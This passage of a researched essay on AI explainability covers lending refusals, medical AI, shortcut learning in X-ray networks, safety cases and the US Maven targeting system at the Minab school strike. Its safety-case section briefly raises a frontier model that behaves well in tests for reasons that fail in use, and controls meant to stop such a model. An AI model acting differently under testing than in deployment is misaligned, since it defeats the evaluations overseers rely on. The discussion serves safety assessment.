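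These protections are still disputed. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations challenged the rollback in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October. In November, the advocacy group Better Markets criticised a federal bank regulator for ignoring the risks to fair lending when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*). Some states are adding their own rules. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show a refused customer all the data the AI used, and provide a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*).

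### What the refused applicant would read

Under the US rule, the bank's letter could be very short. It would state that the bank had refused the loan, give "number of late payments" and "number of open credit cards" as the principal reasons, and include a standard notice about discrimination and the name of the federal agency responsible. The CFPB's *Sample Form C-3* (2022) states that the applicant did not score enough points, but has a separate space for the reasons.

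A good letter under the GDPR would explain more, stating that the bank had used the applicant's income, late payments and credit cards, and that a higher income raised the score while late payments and credit cards lowered it. It could add that the applicant would have passed with 200 dollars more income a month or one fewer card. The applicant could then check the facts, notice that one card was in someone else's name, and ask the bank to decide again.

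If the bank used a network, it could check the statement about the 200 dollars by running the model again. The principal reasons in the American letter would be harder to verify, because they require a feature attribution. In the GDPR letter, the bank would also have to explain how the network used the applicant's data, and a few counterfactuals cannot fully explain that.

A woman could not learn from either letter whether the bank would have approved a man, unless she asked and the bank ran the test. Smith makes the same point about public services, where an explanation of one refused benefit claim may not reveal bias in the data or the influence of the company that supplied the software. Someone with access to many decisions has to look for such problems. Smith therefore wants public monitoring and more citizen involvement as well as explanations.

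### Accuracy before explanation

In medicine, the philosopher Alex John London has argued that accuracy matters more than explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work, and that careful testing justifies their use. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain, and they are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood.

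London also warns that medical theories are often incomplete, so a convincing explanation can lead doctors astray. For example, patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors tried to prevent deaths with drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. Around 1990, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo. Of the 755 patients who took the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo.

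In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of current methods. A heat map may highlight the right part of an X-ray, but the doctor has to guess which feature there the network used. People tend to guess that it was the one they would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues think these methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual patient, and they recommend thorough testing instead, including at hospitals that supplied no training data. They still think explanations can help developers look for faults in a system as a whole.

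The comparison with drugs has limits. Aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, while a network's accuracy can change with the scanner or the mix of patients. Researchers also usually test drugs by giving them to some patients and not others and comparing how the patients fare. They often test diagnostic software only on old records, which can show that its predictions are accurate but not that patients do better when doctors act on them. London's argument supports AI systems that have passed tests as demanding as those for drugs, and many have not.

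Other critics say accuracy cannot replace the reasons patients need to make a choice. Bjerring and Busch (2021) argue that a doctor who relies on a black box may be unable to give patients the information they need to help decide on their care. McDougall (2019) worries about software that ranks cancer treatments by how long patients are likely to survive. A patient might prefer a shorter life with fewer side effects, and a ranking with survival as its built-in goal does not account for that preference.

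These are strong objections to a doctor who simply announces what the computer recommends. But McDougall's patient needs to know only that the treatments are ranked by survival, how reliable the ranking is, and what each treatment would be like, not how the network works. A doctor can tell her all of that about a black box if its makers have tested it well and disclosed what they built it to predict. The case for explaining the individual output is stronger when she has an unusual condition that the tests may not have covered, because the doctor then has to judge whether the system's accuracy applies to her.

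### What 300 successes can certify

Suppose a hospital tests an AI system on 300 scans and it makes no mistakes. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because even a flawed system can be lucky. If it fails on a fraction p of all scans, the chance of 300 successes in a row is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This equals 0.05 when p is about 0.01. If the system failed more than 1 per cent of the time, a perfect result would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. Statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate. When no trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this limit.

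A limit of 1 per cent may be good enough for software that sorts scans into a reading order. But it would allow up to 1,000 failures in 100,000 scans, which would be far too many if each could kill somebody. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred scans of 30 patients provide less evidence than 300 scans of different patients, because a system that can read one scan of a patient's chest can probably read that patient's other scans. The result for the whole group may also be weak evidence about a subgroup. If only 15 of the 300 patients were children, the upper limit for children alone would be about 18 per cent.

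Most importantly, the limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. More trials at the same hospital would not show what happens when the hospital buys a new scanner or the developer updates the software. AI agents are even harder to test, because their own actions can lead them into situations nobody anticipated. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

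### Right for the wrong reason

If a system succeeds for a reason that will not hold elsewhere, an explanation can reveal this before the conditions change. Zech and colleagues (2018) studied networks that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Pneumonia affected 34 per cent of patients in the data from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and about 1 per cent of those in the data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network could therefore do well by recognising where an image came from.

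The researchers measured accuracy by the chance that a network would give a patient with pneumonia a higher score than a patient without it. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH achieved 0.93 on new images from those two places. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have achieved 0.86. On images from a third source, Indiana University, the network's result fell to 0.82.

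Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the source of an image, which it did almost perfectly. Heat maps showed that it relied heavily on the corners, and in some cases on a metal token that technicians place there when they take the X-ray. To test whether the pneumonia network used the same clues, the researchers varied how common pneumonia was at each source in the training data. When the difference between sources was large, the network did better on images from those sources but not on images from Indiana, which is consistent with it recognising the source.

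Testing at another hospital revealed the problem in that case, but DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that it may not always do so. They studied networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, trained on positive and negative images from different sources. Saliency maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The researchers then used a second kind of network to alter images until the classifier's answer changed, and the alterations also affected those markers. The classifiers did worse at new hospitals, but the researchers showed that some shortcuts may work there too, so a system can pass an outside test without using signs of the disease. They concluded that developers should have to examine a system with explanation methods before anyone uses it on patients.

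That conclusion is compatible with most of what Ghassemi and colleagues say. The explanations helped researchers who had time to study many images, form a suspicion and test it. A doctor with one heat map and one patient is in a much worse position. Even for researchers, maps that highlight only the lungs would not prove that a network had learned to recognise the disease, because a shortcut can also lie inside the lungs.

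### Safety cases

Engineers in other fields combine evidence like this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, and *Safety Cases* (2024) counts six British industries that use it.

A hospital's safety case for X-ray software might start with the claim that the software is safe for finding pneumonia in adults, provided a radiologist also reads every image. The hospital would divide this into smaller claims and support each one with evidence. Trials would show how often the software misses pneumonia. Heat maps and altered images would give some assurance that it doesn't rely on markers in the corners of the images. A study of radiologists would show how many of its mistakes they catch, and a monitoring plan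 would cover new scanners. If the study found that radiologists accepted most of the mistakes, the hospital could no longer rely on radiologists to catch them, and it would be clear which part of the argument had failed.

*Safety Cases* describes several kinds of argument that a developer might make about the most advanced AI models, including that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted despite having the ability. Tests and security measures can support the first two. The third depends much more on knowing why the model behaves well, because a model might behave well in tests for reasons that would not hold in use. A developer making this third argument therefore has the greatest need for faithful explanations, which researchers cannot yet reliably provide.

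In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before developers continue any major run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new abilities bring new complexity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, described measures that could supply evidence for such a case. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment at release.

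*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that writing the safety argument down helps developers and outsiders to find its weak points, but that works only if someone is looking for them. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its operators and contractors had completed a safety case for it the year before. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the document was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had been flying for over 30 years. British nuclear operators have to submit their safety cases to a regulator that can refuse permission to operate, but an AI company that judged its own safety cases would have no such check.

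## What can an explanation do for someone who must approve a strike?

A commander cannot undo a missile strike on the wrong building the way a bank can reverse a wrongful refusal. The US armed forces now use AI to help choose targets, mostly through the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven is a decision support system, so a person formally approves each strike. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, as writing in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

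The people who approve strikes may have little time. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds. If 20 commanders had shared the approvals equally and worked without a break, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. The actual number of commanders is not public, and staff can study fixed targets long before a war starts. Even so, an explanation for whoever approves a strike has to be short.

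### From a sensor to an order

In an invented case, US forces are looking for a warehouse where an enemy keeps missiles. They start with sensor data, such as drone video, satellite pictures, radar and intercepted signals. According to CSIS, the US command for the Middle East fed Maven from 179 data sources in 2024 and has since added many more. At this stage there is no model decision to explain, but the engineers and intelligence staff who maintain the sources have to record each item's date and origin and who last checked it, because a later explanation can't supply missing dates. They may have months to do this before a war.

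Next, a computer-vision model draws a box around a truck in the video and labels it a missile carrier. A saliency map could show an analyst which parts of the picture led to the label. But the analyst may have only seconds, and can often check the label faster by looking at the truck. The map is more useful to developers, who can study thousands of boxes over several weeks and might discover that the model is responding to a shadow.

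The analyst also needs to know how often the boxes are wrong, which a saliency map cannot show. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. Current models may do better, but false alarms are a problem whenever the target is rare. Suppose a drone films 1,000 trucks, of which 40 carry missiles. A detector that finds 60 per cent of the missile carriers and mislabels 5 per cent of the other trucks will draw boxes around 24 missile carriers and 48 ordinary trucks, so two-thirds of its boxes will be wrong.

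The system then fuses the sighting of the truck with other reports about the warehouse. Say there was a one in five chance that the warehouse held missiles, which is odds of 1 to 4. Three reports arrive, each four times as likely if there are missiles inside as if there are not. If the reports are independent, each one multiplies the odds by four:

1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

Odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 94 per cent. But if all three reports repeat one old satellite photograph, they amount to one piece of evidence, and the probability is only 50 per cent. A feature attribution could faithfully show that each report added the same amount to the system's score, and an intelligence analyst who read it might become more confident. To find the mistake, the analyst needs to see where each report came from. That could take hours of searching, or a few seconds if the software kept a link to every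 original.

Staff now nominate the warehouse as a target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets in Iran and help choose weapons for them, according to senior officials. Maven can also rank the aircraft or missiles available for a strike by distance, fuel and time. An explanation could show why the warehouse ranked above other targets, and whether it would still have done so without the intercepted signals. Intelligence officers and military lawyers could use this when they have time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that planning a day's air attacks normally takes 72 hours, but that a target about to move may leave only minutes. A language model might write the summary they read, since Maven used Anthropic's Claude during the Iran war. Such a summary can be fluent but unfaithful, so each statement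 should link to its evidence.

Planners also estimate how many civilians the strike would kill. In simplified form, they add up this product for every building in range:

people present × chance that each person is killed

If the warehouse has four civilian workers who each face a 50% chance of death, and a nearby house has six residents who each face a 10% chance, the estimate is 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 deaths. If the house has since become a clinic with 60 people inside, the correct estimate is 2 + 6 = 8. The software would do the arithmetic correctly in both cases, so the error would come from the old data. A planner with a recent picture could find it in minutes if the explanation listed each building, the number of people assumed to be inside, and the date of that information. A counterfactual could then show how much lower the estimate would be at night, when the clinic is closed.

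Finally, the commander decides, usually with a lawyer's advice. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official quoted in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), says operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence. The commander can do little with a list of network features in that time. A page mostly about the warehouse, with very little about the model, would be more useful. It would give the purpose of the strike, the main evidence and its age, anything that contradicts that evidence, and the expected harm.

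### What the official rules ask for

In 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "traceable", requires that relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that people can audit its methods and data sources. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that the weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, notes that the directive's 2023 version also includes explainability as a factor in developing and using such weapons. Neither the principles nor the directive defines how good an explanation has to be. Both predate the "AI-first" strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026, and it is unclear how much weight the Pentagon still gives them.

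In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a legal ban on some autonomous weapons, including any whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This standard concerns a weapon's effects, so understanding its mechanism is not enough. For example, a landmine has a simple mechanism, but the soldier who lays it may not know who will step on it.

NATO's first AI strategy listed "explainability and traceability" among its principles. Sullivan, in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), argues that governments have since moved away from this aim. NATO's revised strategy kept the principles but set no goals for explainability. The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States and other countries adopted in 2023, mentions only transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. Sullivan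 objects that this list covers what goes into a model and not the model itself.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat, experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

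The new rules may not cover Maven. Wood reports that the Pentagon and the Red Cross both define an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without human intervention. If a person approves each strike, even after a very short review, the system falls outside that definition. For now, the main legal limits on such a system are the ordinary laws of war.

### What the law expects a commander to know

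Those laws require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions. Under Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, they must do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so a crew under fire has to check less than staff who have had a building on a list for years.

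Courts judge a commander's decision on the information available at the time, even if the decision later turns out to be wrong. After the Second World War, a US tribunal in Nuremberg tried Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had ordered the destruction of homes and other property in northern Norway because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his retreating army. The pursuit he feared did not happen. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because, given how the situation appeared to him, he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary.

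However, a commander cannot escape blame simply by failing to check the facts. In the 2003 trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the court asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. Courts may investigate what a commander knew and believed, but nobody has to show how the commander's brain reached the decision.

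The test therefore does not automatically rule out advice from an opaque system. A commander may reasonably rely on radar without being able to explain its electronics. Whether it is reasonable to rely on Maven depends on how well it has performed in similar conditions, how recent its data are, and whether there is time for another check. If a recent satellite picture was available, even a perfect explanation of the model's reasoning would not excuse failing to look at it.

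AI can also make more precautions feasible. CSIS recounts that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the gathering, analysts could spend about 33 times as long on each target, or process about 33 times as many targets with no more thought about each. Armed forces that choose to process more targets can hardly argue that using AI left them no time to check each one.

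### Explanations for commanders or for engineers?

Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, argues that the laws of war make explainability essential. Under US naval guidance, combatants are to make an "honest determination" of whether a civilian is taking direct part in hostilities, based on all the relevant facts available. He thinks this is difficult for a commander who doesn't know the basis of an AI system's answer. Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is even harder, because the advantage of a strike changes as the war changes. Germany has said that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible. If an opaque model does the weighing, the commander may lose control of the judgement without realising it.

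He makes a similar argument about precautions. Commanders cannot properly verify a target if they don't know what information led the system to suggest it or how the system weighed that information. *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (Lindelauf and Meerveld, 2025) also makes transparency the starting point for trust.

Wood thinks explanations mainly help the people who design and repair military AI. He points out that many autonomous weapons use little or no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for instance, homes in on the kind of radio signals that radar stations emit. A soldier who knows when the missile works and when it fails can use it responsibly without being able to explain each choice of target. If a more complicated weapon operates without human supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations during the mission. An advance list of everything that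 might influence its decisions would be too long to use or would leave out something important.

Wood warns that when a person does supervise the system, a short explanation may omit the factor that caused the error, and a complete one may take too long to read in combat. Even good explanations could do harm if commanders treat them as a substitute for training. Commanders might assume that anyone who has used one explainable system can operate another, or send a system into battle because it is labelled "explainable", without anyone who knows how it tends to behave.

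Wood's alternative is to treat the person in charge like the handler of a combat dog. Nobody can read the dog's mind, but the handler has trained with it long enough to know when it will behave unpredictably. An animal psychologist might explain dogs' behaviour better and still be worse at predicting what this dog will do. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, but doubts that a written description would let a stranger do the same.

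This works well for a weapon that a crew uses repeatedly in training, but less well for choosing buildings to attack from a distance. A dog handler sees almost at once when the dog has made a mistake, whereas an officer who approves a strike on a building hundreds of kilometres away may never learn that it was the wrong one. Each target is also new, and the quality of the information about it can vary from one building to the next, so an officer can't learn which database entries are out of date just by becoming familiar with the software.

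Sullivan's argument combines two demands. A commander needs to know what information supports a recommendation, and might also want to know how the model weighted it. The first demand is closer to what the law requires and easier to meet, because a planner can check a dated photograph without understanding a neural network. The second is closer to what Wood criticises, and there are no reliable methods for meeting it yet. It still matters when the model does more than gather evidence, for example when it classifies someone's movements as resembling a fighter's. Nobody can check that classification by taking another photograph. If the commander cannot find out what the resemblance consists of, it is safer to require independent evidence before attacking.

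### Do soldiers trust military AI too much?

Yahli Shereshevsky, a law scholar writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), argues that critics of military AI often assume, without much evidence, that officers will accept whatever it recommends. Other research describes algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on machines when the stakes are high.

The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a study planned by Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler in which military personnel would make simulated targeting decisions. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in July in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports the results. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. According to the paper's summary, reproduced in Schneier's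 *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but adding "explainable AI" features reduced this aversion and led them to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

The meaning of the result depends on what those features contained. According to a commenter on Schneier's post, both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and the second added three pieces of source data to each scenario. If so, participants saw some of the evidence about the target, and the experiment supports giving officers that evidence. It would be much weaker evidence about whether they benefit from an explanation of how the model works.

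Lower aversion helps when a recommendation is right but could lead to more wrongful strikes when the recommendation is wrong, so it does not by itself show that people rely on the system appropriately. The published summary does not report whether explanations helped anyone reject a bad target.

The experiments are evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to AI, but volunteers in a study do not have hundreds of other targets waiting. Another of Schneier's readers quotes the paper's passage about Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza. The passage cites reports that many operators came to trust Lavender so much that they approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. An army can also rely too much on software even when its individual officers are sceptical. If it cuts reviewers because it expects the software to be right, those who remain may not have time to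 pursue their doubts.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had required 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. They see this as a model for other military tasks, such as supplying ammunition, though they acknowledge that these would bring new risks. But cutting the staff this much also removes many people who might have noticed that something was wrong.

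People may also ignore the machine altogether, in which case an explanation of its advice cannot help them. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments in which participants decided whether to use lethal force in realistic simulations. The results suggest that people may sometimes give the system's data no consideration, although most researchers in the field assume they will give it at least some.

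### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that it killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

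According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had still not published its findings on 26 November, so this account rests mainly on unnamed officials and other sources who spoke to journalists. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. A week later, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing blamed humans.

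Later reports described missed opportunities to correct the data. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the attack, but others missed the analyst's note, and the military's systems did not share information. In July, three sources told CNN that senior officials had received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre*). Staff nevertheless added the targets to a strike list.

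In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unreleased review. Torpey says that officials involved in the review described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on Palantir's software. IBTimes UK's *Overreliance on Palantir AI System Contributed to US Strike* (2026) also lists compressed target reviews and weakened safeguards for civilians. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Both claims can be true, because people can rely too much on software that works as designed.

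An account of the model's reasoning would have helped with only some of these reported failures.

| Reported failure | Would an account of the model's reasoning reveal it? | What could have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| The intelligence was years old | Only if it included the dates of the sources | A rule that old entries expire unless someone checks them |
| An analyst's note did not reach the right people | No, if the model never received the note | Connected records, or a search for contrary evidence |
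| Officials bypassed warnings about the list | No | A block on strikes until somebody resolves the warning |
| People relied too much on the software | Possibly, if it showed how weak the evidence was | Independent checks and known error rates |
| Reviews were too short | No | More reviewers or fewer targets |

Suppose Maven recommended the site because a database listed it as a military target. A completely faithful explanation would have been "the database lists this as a military target", which would have been true and might have made the strike look better supported. It would have exposed the problem only if it had included the date of the entry and an officer had time to ask for a new picture.

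Explanation methods describe how a model used the information it received, so they cannot reveal a document, such as the analyst's note, in a system the model never searched. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that access to data was the main obstacle to extending AI to the other military tasks they studied. Units often keep the information in their own spreadsheets and slides. AI could help by finding an old note and placing it beside the target, but it would be doing so as a search tool, not by explaining itself.

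For the failures reported at Minab, the Political Declaration's demand for auditable data sources looks more useful than Sullivan suggests. But if the Pentagon finds an error inside the model, such as a vision system mistaking a school for a barracks, engineers would need more than auditable data sources. They would also need to know what the model had responded to and whether it would make the same mistake elsewhere.

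Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that simply copies existing military tasks can make the same errors happen faster. He thinks armed forces could ask for tools that help prevent civilian harm but rarely do. Palantir has begun to emphasise civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

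### Who answers for a wrongful strike

Commanders also act on judgements they cannot fully explain, and their subordinates may have to follow orders they don't understand. War on the Rocks gives the example of the American Civil War general William Sherman, who doubted Ulysses Grant's plan to capture Vicksburg but carried out his part, and the plan worked. A defender of opaque AI could argue that armies have always depended on this kind of trust. The usual reply is that a commander can be questioned, trained and punished.

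Questioning works best on matters of fact. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the Minab investigation would include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. An officer may give a sincere but false account of why the target seemed convincing. Investigators can more easily establish whether the officer received a warning, because they can check the answer against messages and other people's accounts.

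Investigators should also compare a person's account with the machine's records. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's computer records showed that it was climbing. Wood attributes the disaster to overconfidence in the ship's combat system and poor cooperation between people and machines, and doubts that explainable software would have prevented it. But the records let investigators discover that the crew's account was wrong. A log of what Maven received, what it displayed and who approved each step would serve the same purpose, and would be better evidence than asking Maven's language model afterwards why it had recommended the target.

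Training depends on somebody finding out what went wrong. Lewis warns that armed forces cannot tell whether AI is making things better or worse unless they assess the effects of operations that use it. The same applies to people, since an officer who never learns that a target was a school has no reason to act differently next time.

Punishment is less certain than the argument implies. In 2015, a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators concluded that nobody had known the building was a hospital. The Navy punished no one for shooting down the airliner, though in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims.

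Even an uncertain threat of punishment can make officers more careful. Wood thinks it is reasonable to hold a combat dog's handler responsible for the dog's mistakes. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation could be held responsible in the same way, provided the officer had enough time and information to reject it. Without that time and information, the officer would take the blame for other people's decisions despite having the least control over the process.

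At Minab, the reasonable-commander test could therefore give different answers for different people. A reviewer who saw only an entry for a military site might have had little reason to doubt it. Anyone who knew that the list was years out of date and let the strike go ahead would bear much more responsibility. The people who decided how many targets each reviewer had to handle, or who bought a system without requiring it to display the age of its data, might also bear more responsibility. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN regards the attack as a war crime, according to heise online's *UN* (2026). Convicting an individual would generally require proof of what they knew or intended, but a state can owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

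The Pentagon holds much of the evidence needed to divide responsibility in this way. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. By July, lawmakers were demanding the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months. Investigators can question people in a way that they cannot question Maven, but nine months after the strike the families of the dead had still not been told the answers.
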